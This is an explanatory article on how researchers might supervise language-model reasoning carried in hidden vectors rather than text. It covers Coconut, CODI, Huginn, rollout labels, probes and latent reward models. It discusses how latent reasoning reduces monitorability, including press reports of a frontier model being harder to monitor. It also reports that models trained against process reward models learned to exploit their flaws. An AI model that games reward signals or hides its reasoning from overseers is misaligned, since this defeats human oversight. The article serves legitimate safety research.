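# Supervising reasoning that is not written in words: decoders, probes and reward models for latent steps

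## What is latent reasoning, and what does it take away from a supervisor?

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries forward as hidden vectors, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers, instead of writing it down. Most reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, a running text of partial results that they then read back. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that they do this because a transformer, the network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. A problem that needs more than one pass through those layers must send an intermediate result back to the bottom layer, as either text or a vector. Using a vector saves the computation needed to convert the result into words and back, and may keep detail that words drop, but a person cannot read it.

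### Grading steps in written text

Take a small word problem. Maya has 4 packs of 6 pencils, gives away 9 pencils and then buys 10 more. How many does she have? A model writes:

1. 4 × 6 = 24
2. 24 − 9 = 13
3. 13 + 10 = 23

The right answer is 25. Checking only the final answer shows that 23 is wrong, but not which line caused the error. A grader who reads line by line passes the first, fails the second, and can see that the third is correct arithmetic on a wrong input. If the model makes another mistake and writes 13 + 10 = 25, the final answer passes the check, and only the grader who reads line by line can catch the errors.

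Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often models reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Training on final answers and training on reasoning steps gave similar rates of wrong answers. Among solutions with the right answer, however, 12.4% of those from the best model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone had a faulty step, compared with 3.8% of those from the best model trained with feedback on its steps. The annotators often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

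Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result. A process reward model is trained to grade each step itself, so that people don't have to read every solution. In the best-known example, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. Training used the labels only as far as the first mistake. At the end of each step, the finished model estimates the probability that the step is correct, and these probabilities are multiplied to score the whole solution. If it gave Maya's three lines 0.99, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.04, and the 0.05 would direct a reviewer to the second line.

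Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model by sampling N solutions to each problem, keeping the one the model ranked highest, and checking its answer (best-of-N selection). It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and maths exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

All of this depends on steps that a grader can read and tell apart. The steps were in English and algebra, and each was on its own line because Lightman and colleagues had first trained the solution-writing model to format them that way. Written steps don't always show how a model reached its answer, since it can write one line of reasoning and rely on another, but a grader can at least check whether "24 − 9 = 13" is true.

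### Three ways to reason in vectors

Later experiments on reading hidden reasoning mostly use three designs.

Coconut is the simplest. Normally a language model turns its last hidden state, the vector that leaves its top layer, into a word, and then turns that word back into a vector as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the word. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and from there each hidden state goes straight back in:

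$$h_t = f\big(e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\, h_i,\, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the transformer, and $e(x_1)$ to $e(x_i)$ are the vectors for the words of the question and the marker. Each later $h$ is a latent thought, also called a continuous thought. A second marker switches the model back to ordinary text for the answer.

The model needs written solutions, not just answers, to learn this. Hao and colleagues began with full written solutions and, in stages, replaced the first written step with latent thoughts, then the first two, and so on. For GSM8K, they used two latent thoughts per step over three stages, then added a last stage that kept those six thoughts and removed any remaining written steps. Without this staged curriculum, accuracy was 14.4%, slightly below that of a model with no intermediate steps.

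CODI, by Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, keeps nearly the same loop but passes each hidden state through a small extra network $g$ before it goes back in:

$$h_t = f\big(e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\, g(h_i), \dots, g(h_{t-1})\big)$$

The larger difference is in the training, where one model acts as both teacher and student. As teacher it learns to write out the reference solution, and as student it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first trains the teacher to produce correct text, the second trains the student to produce the correct answer, and the third pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". At that point the teacher has the whole written solution in its context, and the student must reach a similar internal state without it. Shen and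 colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's solution because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, and the student would learn nothing about the reasoning.

Huginn-3.5B loops in a different place. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it from scratch, on ordinary text, with a block of four layers that runs again and again before the model produces each word:

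$$\mathbf{e} = P(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{s}_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \mathbf{s}_i = R(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{s}_{i-1}), \qquad \mathbf{p} = C(\mathbf{s}_r)$$

Two opening layers $P$ encode the text. The state $\mathbf{s}_0$ starts as random noise, and a four-layer block $R$ revises it $r$ times, receiving the encoded text again on every pass. Two closing layers $C$ then turn the last state into probabilities for the next word. The number of passes varied during training around a mean of 32, which is also the usual setting when the model is used. With 32 passes, the model applies 132 layers in sequence using only eight distinct layers.

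The table gives the GSM8K accuracy, in percent, that Hao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues reported for their own systems. The Huginn row comes from *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who prompted the model to answer immediately without training it on the task, so that row is not directly comparable with the others.

| System | Base model | Latent states | No steps | Latent steps | Written steps |
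|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 6 | 16.5 | 34.1 | 42.9 |
| CODI | GPT-2 | 6 | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| CODI | Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Huginn | Huginn-3.5B | 32 per word | – | 4.9 | 24.9 |

These are small models doing school arithmetic. The GPT-2 model behind Coconut has 124 million parameters, according to TRAILS's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends Coconut and CODI to a larger model, but even that one has only four billion parameters.

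### What counts as a step

Coconut comes closest to having steps like those in written reasoning, because it replaces each written line with two thoughts. But the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the text after the thoughts, so a thought need not contain the line it replaced. Hao and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an advantage. In a logic puzzle about invented categories, they found that after one thought the model spread its probability over several possible next moves, with 0.33 on the most likely one. After the second thought, it put 0.87 on a continuation of a different move. If a single vector does hold several candidate steps at once, a supervisor has no single claim to mark right or wrong. This interpretation is disputed, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that on such puzzles the models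 almost always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts.

CODI uses six latent thoughts for every problem, an arbitrary number given that the reference solutions in the arithmetic data have between one and eight steps. The training compares student and teacher only after the last thought, so it doesn't tie the third thought to the third line of the solution.

Researchers choose what to call a "step" in Huginn. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, call each of the 32 passes a thinking step. Lu and colleagues looked for signs that the passes behave like steps, using 67 problems of the form 2 × 3 + 1 that the model had answered correctly. A model working in order should compute the 6 before the 7. Instead, both numbers became more prominent together in the hidden states over the first few passes, with no separate phase for the intermediate result. The order of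 the two numbers tended to flip around the sixth pass, which Lu and colleagues did not explain, and they allow that their tools may have missed something subtler. More passes also improved accuracy on GSM8K very little, from 3.1% at 4 passes to 4.9% at 32, with no further gain at 256.

Other looped models make the counting even harder. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, an openly released family trained with up to four passes. A learned gate controls when the model leaves the loop, so an easy word may never have a third pass to grade. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the performance of looped models typically peaks at one depth and drops sharply beyond it, so a pass can make the result worse without containing anything one would call a mistake.

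So the supervisor loses the ability to read the reasoning, the boundaries between steps, and perhaps the standard for judging whether a step is correct. Du and colleagues concede that a latent thought may not be correct or incorrect on its own, and they judge a latent trajectory, the whole sequence of thoughts, by whether it ends in the right answer.

### Is latent reasoning in deployed use?

Public evidence about frontier models is limited and recent. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a 1 September 2026 report in The Information that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms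 AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the reported technique "recurrent depth", the term Geiping and colleagues use for Huginn's design. Some headlines went further, such as Chivers's (2026) *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*.

OpenAI's own statements, as relayed by the press, are narrower. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, cites a company blog post in which OpenAI reported that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. Xataka's *Lo más inquietante de GPT-6 Astra y Claude Fable 5.1* draws the same comparison from OpenAI's safety evaluation of 3 September, and adds that OpenAI does not describe Astra as systematically hiding its chain of thought. The Russian business outlet Инк describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra that lists architecture among the causes of less transparent reasoning, along with training methods,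 growing capability and the wish to save computation. In these accounts, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor but does not say that it reasons in continuous vectors. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth still rests on press reporting.

The line between the two kinds of model is also less sharp than the news suggests, because ordinary models do some unwritten reasoning within a single pass through their layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that models such as GPT-5.5, with no written steps, are right half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. Looping raises the limit on such reasoning. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much sequential thinking an architecture permits without writing. Redwood wants AI companies to disclose how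 much their designs allow, which outsiders currently have to guess.

### Readers, and how to judge them

Researchers have tried three kinds of reader, meaning any instrument that turns a latent thought into words or a score.

Decoders translate the model's hidden vector into language. A vocabulary projection, which takes little compute, applies the model's own output layer to the vector and lists the highest-scoring words. A verbalizer is a second language model trained to describe the vector in sentences.

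A probe is a small classifier that predicts only the property it was trained on. Researchers collect hidden vectors, label each one for that property, such as whether the answer was right, and train the classifier to predict the label.

Latent reward models score latent thoughts or whole trajectories directly, as a process reward model scores written reasoning steps. Some are little more than probes whose scores are used to choose between trajectories or to train the model.

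Whatever the reader, four tests decide whether its verdicts could stand in for the marks on Maya's three lines.

It should be accurate: its verdicts should agree with the truth on problems it has not seen, more often than a cheap guess would.

It should also locate the faulty step, which is harder than forecasting the answer. A reader that has learned only that subtraction problems tend to end in wrong answers might give every step of Maya's solution a low score. It would predict wrong answers rather well but would not single out line 2. Training can push a reader toward forecasting even when the reasoning is written in text. Many process reward models learn from rollout labels (the share of sampled completions from a given point that end in the right answer), and *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes that this amounts to training a value model, which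 forecasts the outcome.

A supervisor's verdict on a latent step should reflect the information the model uses. A classifier can easily detect information in a vector that plays no part in producing the answer. If a probe finds "13" in a latent thought, a supervisor can test whether the model uses it by altering the thought so that the probe finds "15" and checking whether the answer changes from 23 to 25. Supervisors can't be sure that a model uses its written reasoning either, but with latent reasoning they also can't be sure that the translation into words is accurate.

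Finally, the signal should survive optimization pressure, which means selecting outputs or changing the model's weights to raise the score. For reasoning written in text, the evidence is mixed. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues held up well under best-of-N selection, and its lead over the outcome-trained reward model grew as N increased. But they deliberately did not train the solution-writing model against it. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that when others have done so, models have learned to exploit systematic flaws in the reward model, raising their scores without reasoning any better. A person reading the text has some chance of noticing this. Latent reasoning leaves no text to read, so the decoder, probe or reward model being optimized against may be the only way to inspect it.

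## How can a vector be labelled a good or bad step?

Probes and latent reward models learn from labelled examples, so someone has to decide which latent thoughts are good before training starts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists the usual sources of labels for written steps: human annotation, sampled completions, and automated judging, in which another model grades the step. Annotators and judges need something to read, but a latent thought in the GPT-2 version of Coconut is a list of 768 numbers, with no claim to mark right or wrong. A second language model can't judge the list either, because only the model that produced a latent thought can interpret it, as Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise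 calls existing process supervision incompatible with continuous vectors.

### Copying the verdict on the final answer

The easiest substitute for judging each step is to check the final answer and give every step the same label. *LanteRn* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images partly in latent vectors, relies mainly on a reward for the final answer because it has no direct supervision of the quality of the thoughts.

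If a latent model answers 23 to the problem about Maya's pencils, all six of its thoughts get a 0, including any that correctly encode 4 × 6 = 24. Over many problems, such labels still carry some information, because good early thoughts will appear more often in successful trajectories. But in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025), a latent reward model trained on labels of this kind chose answers less accurately than a majority vote.

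### Sampling completions from each step

A better substitute comes from work on written reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step, had a language model finish it several times, and checked the answers. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the answers from $N$ completions of the solution up to step $i$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer, the step gets one of two labels:

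$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of completions that are correct. The hard label is 1 if even one of them is.

The method also works for vectors because nobody has to read the step. Wang, Vu and colleagues applied it to Coconut on GSM8K. They sampled five latent trajectories per training problem, dropped those that repeated an answer, and ran ten completions from each of the six thoughts in every remaining trajectory. A study by You and colleagues used only soft labels and ran far more completions to compute them: 128 for each of six thoughts in eight trajectories, or 6,144 per problem. Even for written steps, *SCAN* (2025) identifies the heavy computation and the high share of wrong labels as the two main problems with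 this approach.

Ten completions give a rough estimate. If a state leads to the right answer 10% of the time, all ten completions fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the state gets a positive hard label 65% of the time. If a state succeeds half the time, its soft label has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. About a third of the time, its label will be 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of completions, assuming that they are independent.

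| Completions | Positive hard label if 1% succeed | Positive hard label if 10% succeed | Standard error of soft label near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 34% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 0.11 |
| 128 | 72% | almost 100% | 0.04 |

More completions make the soft label more precise, but they also make the hard label more lenient. *Math-Shepherd* compared both kinds of label with human marks on 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with four completions and less often with more, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human marks. In the test set that Wang, Vu and colleagues built with twenty completions per thought, 28.2% of latent steps got a positive hard label, although only 18.5% of trajectories ended in the right answer. Some of the difference must come from good steps in trajectories that failed later, and some from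 lucky completions, but the labels can't separate the two.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives a good reason for using hard labels on written mathematics. If the reasoning so far contains a real error, no sound continuation should reach the right answer, so a single success is evidence that the steps are correct, false positives aside. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their reward models got worse as they required more of a step's eight completions to succeed before labelling the step correct.

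This logic is weaker for a latent model, because the model can sometimes get the answer from the question alone. When Wang, Vu and colleagues replaced Coconut's thoughts entirely with random noise, at least one of five attempts was still right on 12.6% of problems. Hard labelling would mark some of those meaningless states as good steps.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance*, try to subtract what the question contributes. Instead of sampling completions, they measure $S$, the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of the correct answer. They then swap the latent state $z_t$ for $\tilde z_t$, a state from the same point in another problem's trajectory, and measure again:

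$$\Delta_t = S(z_t; x, a^*) - S(\tilde z_t; x, a^*)$$

The question $x$ and the answer $a^*$ stay the same, so a state gets credit only for supporting the answer better than a state borrowed from an unrelated problem. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a similar comparison for written steps, scoring each step by how far it shifts the model towards the right answer and away from a plausible wrong one. This cut the resources needed for labelling by more than 80% compared with sampling completions. But a probable answer isn't always the one the model writes, so Zeng and Zhang add a separate reward at the last state for a correct answer.

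### Making a deterministic model vary

Sampling completions requires a model that can continue the same reasoning in different ways. A model that writes its reasoning does this easily because it samples each word from a probability distribution. Coconut and CODI use no randomness while they reason, so the same question always produces the same six vectors. Sampling the words of the answer adds variety only after the reasoning is over.

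Wang, Vu and colleagues got around this with dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network on each pass. Dropout is normally used only in training, but they left it on while Coconut produced its latent thoughts and turned it off for the written answer. At least one of 32 runs reached the right answer on 44.4% of GSM8K test problems, compared with 31.1% for a single run, so runs on the same problem sometimes differed in whether they got it right.

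You and colleagues tested dropout against Gaussian noise, which means adding a small random vector to each thought before the model uses it:

$$h_t^{*} = h_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Dropout found a correct answer to more problems than Gaussian noise at almost every number of samples, but Gaussian noise held up better as randomness increased. The right amount of noise depended heavily on the model. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 to 0.7 worked well for GPT-2 models, while Llama-3.2-1B models needed 0.01 to 0.03.

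Huginn starts work on every word from a random state, which gives a researcher different trajectories to compare but not different continuations of the same one. After the tenth pass, for example, the remaining passes for that word depend only on the current state and the text, so variety can come only from the words that follow. Dropout has a similar limitation at the end of a Coconut trajectory. If dropout is off after the sixth thought and the model always writes its most probable answer, all ten completions from that thought are identical, and the thought's label only records whether the final answer is correct.

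These methods also change what a label means. Coconut normally runs without dropout, so if it always writes its most probable answer, a given thought either leads to the right answer or doesn't. With dropout, a soft label of 0.7 means that 70% of runs were right when some of the model's units were randomly switched off. With Gaussian noise, it means that 70% of runs from states near the original one were right. Both labels measure how well the reasoning withstands a disturbance whose size the researcher chooses. You et al. chose the size that maximized the share of problems on which at least one of 64 samples was right, which may not be the setting closest to the model's normal behaviour. In the two questions they plotted, heavy dropout pushed the thoughts far from their usual position, which hurt accuracy on the easy question but made a right answer more likely on the hard one. The same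 thought could therefore get a different label at a different dropout rate.

One solution is to build randomness into the model. Zeng and Zhang train theirs to output a mean and a spread for the next latent thought, then draw the thought from that distribution during both training and use. The success rate from a state then describes the model people would actually run. The loss in accuracy depends on the model. On GSM8K, their method scored 28.2% with GPT-2, close to CODI's 29.5% in the same comparison, but only 34.1% with Llama-3.2-1B, where CODI scored 50.1%.

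### Latent Thought Credit

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Credit*, measured the noise in labels from sampled answers and designed a training method to reduce it. They used Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, much larger than the GPT-2 models used in most of this research.

In Zhao and colleagues' method, each latent step is a weighted average of word vectors. The model scores every word in its vocabulary, and the method adds random noise to the scores, converts them into weights, and feeds the resulting average back into the model. Zhao and colleagues use "latent thought" to mean the whole sequence of these steps, or latent trajectory.

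For each problem they sample $K$ trajectories, freeze the model's context at the end of each one, and sample $M$ answers from that fixed context. If $r_{ij}$ is the reward for answer $j$ from trajectory $i$, the trajectory's estimated value is the average over its answers:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}$$

Training then uses two advantages, numbers that express how much better something did than its alternatives:

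$$A_i^{\text{think}} = \frac{\hat\mu_i - \text{mean}(\hat\mu)}{\text{std}(\hat\mu) + \epsilon}, \qquad A_{ij}^{\text{ans}} = \frac{r_{ij} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

The thought advantage compares a trajectory with the other trajectories for the same problem and controls the update to the latent steps. The answer advantage compares an answer with all $K \times M$ answers to the problem and controls the update to the answer's words. In the main setting, with two trajectories and four answers each, suppose three answers from trajectory A are right and one from trajectory B is. Training makes A's latent steps more likely and B's less likely. B's one right answer still gets a positive advantage for its words, but that advantage no longer reinforces the latent steps before it. An extra loss term pulls the model's noise-free latent steps towards those of the better trajectories.

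With this method, the 3B model averaged 70.2% over five maths and science benchmarks. It averaged 69.3% with HRPO, a latent reasoning method without the separate estimate for each trajectory. A version of the multi-answer idea for written reasoning averaged 68.6%, and GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that gives each complete solution a single advantage, averaged 68.5%. The 7B model's averages, in the same order, were 75.3%, 74.1%, 71.6% and 68.5%, although HRPO beat this method on two of the five benchmarks.

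Some of this gain seems to come from how the method assigns credit. When Zhao and colleagues gave each complete attempt a single advantage and kept the rest of the method, the 3B model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6%. With two trajectories per problem, accuracy was 82.3% with one answer per trajectory, 84.5% with four and barely higher with eight. The differences are modest and reported without error bars, and the 84.5% comes from the best checkpoint seen during training.

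The measurements of label noise are more informative. Zhao and colleagues sampled four trajectories for each of 256 GSM8K test problems, and 40 answers for each trajectory. They used 32 of the answers as a reference for the trajectory's true value and checked how well estimates from up to eight of the others matched it. The ordering error in the table is how often the estimates put two trajectories in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half an error, so guessing would score about 0.5.

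| Answers per trajectory | Average error before training | Average error after training | Ordering error before training | Ordering error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.351 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.315 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.262 | 0.438 |

Sampling more answers helps, but after training, comparing two trajectories using even eight answers each was only slightly better than guessing, because the trajectories for a given problem had become almost equally good. The variance in success rate between them fell from 0.0244 to 0.0043, while the variance from sampling different answers to the same trajectory rose from 0.0376 to 0.0568. Averaging four answers cuts the sampling variance to about 0.014, which is still more than three times the variance between trajectories. Ordering mistakes also matter less when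 the trajectories are so similar. With eight answers, choosing the trajectory with the highest estimate lowered the success rate by only 0.025 compared with choosing the best one.

However, the thought advantages barely depend on the gap in right answers between trajectories. With two trajectories, they are practically the same size whether the counts are four and three or four and none, so a chance difference can change the model as much as a real one. Every latent step in a trajectory also gets the same thought advantage, so the method gives no step-level signal, although it estimates the value of a whole trajectory more reliably.

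### Promising steps and valid steps

Even with better sampling, a rollout label would still measure promise, meaning how likely a state is to end in the right answer. To find the faulty step, a supervisor needs to know validity, meaning whether the step itself is correct.

Suppose that after some latent thought the model's state contains 13 as the result of 24 − 9. Eight of ten completions still answer 25, because the model can also work out that giving away 9 pencils and buying 10 is a gain of one, and add that to 24. The soft label is 0.8 and the hard label is 1. In another trajectory the state contains the correct 15, but the model gets the last addition wrong in seven of ten completions, so the soft label is 0.3. A reward model trained on these soft labels would learn to prefer the incorrect step. Using 128 completions would make the labels more precise, but they would still measure how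 often the model reaches 25, not whether the step is correct.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this confusion on written reasoning. They trained 7B reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a maths solution. The model trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by sampled completions scored an average of 40.1 out of 100. The average was 46.5 when a language model labelled the steps of the same solutions, and 56.5 with 264,000 human-labelled examples. The model trained on sampled completions did best on the easy problems of GSM8K, where it scored 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels, and far worse on olympiad-level problems.

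The gap was widest for solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, as in Maya's case. A reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the faulty step in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. Yet when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of eight solutions, the model trained on their sampled completions did slightly better than the one trained on human labels. Best-of-N selection is scored only on the final answer, so a reward model that judges promise well can do well on it even if it judges validity poorly.

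Defenders of latent reward models can reply that researchers often train process reward models for text on the same labels, and that these models are useful. *Math-Shepherd* used one to choose among 256 solutions to each of 500 harder maths problems. The model picked a correct solution 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 39.4% for a majority vote. If the aim is only to get more answers right, promise may be the better thing to measure. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these labels still depend on the final answer, which is true for both text and vectors.

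With text, though, people can check the labels and correct them. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its hard labels were 86% accurate, which its researchers could measure only by reading and marking 160 steps. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read every solution and kept only those where it agreed with the sampled completions about where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. Their final 7B model, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Brbic, 2026) does not use the final answer and locates the first error from the probabilities that a language model assigns to words.

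A reward model for text also has the step as input. Even if its training labels are noisy, it can learn that lines like "24 − 9 = 13" tend to appear in failed solutions, because false subtractions look alike from one problem to the next. Whether faulty latent thoughts also resemble one another is an empirical question. To filter the labels on latent thoughts as Zhang and colleagues filtered theirs, a researcher would first need a decoder that turns each vector into a claim somebody can check.

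## Can a reward model tell good latent steps from bad ones?

Three groups have trained reward models on latent thoughts and reached different conclusions. Du et al. reported that a classifier can separate right from wrong trajectories in Huginn, with almost no errors on one dataset. Wang et al. built reward models for Coconut and found that they barely helped. You et al. also worked with Coconut and reported that a different training loss made a latent reward model effective. Each group measured success differently, and their results differ less than their conclusions do.

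### A classifier for Huginn

Huginn makes 32 passes for every token it writes (a token is a word or part of one), so an answer of $L$ tokens produces $32 \times L$ hidden vectors. Du and colleagues average these vectors over the tokens, which leaves one vector for each pass. A two-layer transformer reads the 32 averages in order, and a small network, the MLP below, turns the mean of its outputs into a probability $r$ that the answer is right:

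$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} h_{t,j}, \qquad (u_1, \dots, u_{32}) = \text{Transformer}(\bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_{32}), \qquad r = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\text{MLP}\Big(\tfrac{1}{32}\sum_{t=1}^{32} u_t\Big)\Big)$$

Here $h_{t,j}$ is the state for token $j$ after pass $t$. The classifier, which Du and colleagues call lightweight, takes 0.08 seconds to score a GSM8K answer that Huginn takes 39.5 seconds to produce. But it isn't small, since two standard transformer layers of the size they describe have about 600 million parameters, nearly five times as many as the whole GPT-2 model behind Coconut.

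The training data had five trajectories per problem, each sampled from a different random starting state and labelled by its final answer. MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, has only 374 training problems, so it got 50 trajectories per problem. The classifier gives one score to the whole trajectory, so for Maya's pencils it might return 0.2 without indicating where the subtraction went wrong.

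They measured the classifier mainly by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct trajectory higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect classifier. They then sampled 20 trajectories for each test question and chose one with a rule that favours high scores but keeps some randomness. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

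| Dataset | AUC, first 10 tokens | AUC, last 10 tokens | AUC, all tokens | Accuracy without selection (%) | Accuracy with selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 0.742 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| MBPP | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.807 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.671 | 50.0 | 51.7 |

The gain is largest on GSM8K. A second set of results, apparently for the same setting, gives 37.8% instead of 38.5%, still well above majority voting (33.3%) or choosing by the model's own confidence (34.2%).

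Du and colleagues also tested how early the signal appears by training 32 classifiers on SVAMP and another 32 on MBPP. The first in each set received only the first pass, the second received the first two, and so on. The AUC rose with more passes and then levelled off, close to 1.0 for SVAMP and around 0.8 for MBPP. They conclude that a classifier can often predict whether an answer is right from the first few thinking steps.

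However, Huginn finishes all its passes for one token before it starts the next, so a classifier restricted to the first pass still receives that pass for every token, including the last. It can't compute its score until Huginn has written the whole answer. Each pass also takes in the encoded text again, so even the earliest states carry information about what Huginn wrote. The curve therefore doesn't show that a supervisor could catch a mistake before the model commits to an answer.

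### What an AUC near 1.0 measures

If a right trajectory and a wrong one come from different questions, a classifier can rank them correctly just by detecting which question is easier. Du and colleagues describe a standard evaluation over the whole test set, which would pool trajectories from different questions.

This makes a large difference on SVAMP, because Huginn's answers to a given question are usually all right or all wrong. Of the 1,000 test questions, it answered 486 correctly on every sample, 454 incorrectly on every sample, and only 60 with a mixture. A scorer could ignore the trajectory and simply look up the question's group, giving a high score for always-right questions, a medium score for mixed ones, and a low score for always-wrong ones. With 20 samples per question and mixed questions split evenly between right and wrong, its pooled AUC would be 0.998. That beats the classifier's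 0.987, even though the scorer can't distinguish between two attempts at the same question. Pooled AUC barely reflects this failure, because only about 6 in every 100,000 pairs of right and wrong trajectories would come from the same question.

The selection results are better evidence because selection always compares attempts at the same question. With selection, Huginn answered 538 SVAMP questions correctly, an accuracy of 53.8%. Every sampled attempt was right on 486 questions, so if the selection drew on the same samples, it found a right answer on 52 of the 60 mixed questions. The accuracy without selection, 51.7%, implies about 31 of the 60. Du and colleagues also tried 16 passes instead of 32, which left 136 mixed questions. The same arithmetic gives 123 of those right with selection and 66 without.

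So the classifier contains information about individual attempts, and on SVAMP it seems rather good at judging them. But the AUC doesn't show how good, and the calculation can't be repeated for GSM8K because the number of mixed questions isn't available. An AUC computed separately within each mixed question would show how well the classifier judges individual attempts.

### Is the classifier checking steps or answers?

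Huginn's last pass leads directly to its output, so a classifier that reads this pass might be scoring only the answer and not the steps that led to it.

On GSM8K, the classifier is probably also scoring a written solution. Huginn's accuracy was 32.6% in Du and colleagues' experiments, far above the 4.9% that Lu and colleagues measured without written steps. Huginn also took more than six times as long to answer a GSM8K question as an SVAMP one, with the same number of passes per token, so its GSM8K answers must have been much longer. The classifier's AUC on GSM8K was 0.742 using only the first ten tokens of the answer and 0.863 using only the last ten, as expected if much of the signal comes from the end of a worked solution.

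Du and colleagues didn't compare the classifier with a reward model that reads text, although one could have scored the same solutions. They argue that text-based verifiers may not apply to Huginn because its reasoning takes place in hidden states. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the classifier gets from the vectors that it couldn't have got from the text.

The transfer results also suggest that the classifier isn't checking steps. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset and used it to select answers on another. It still improved on the unaided model, even when the tasks had little in common. For example, a classifier trained on CommonsenseQA helped on all three maths datasets. A single classifier trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialized ones. Du and colleagues hope this could lead to a general-purpose latent reward model, although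 they acknowledge transfer isn't complete.

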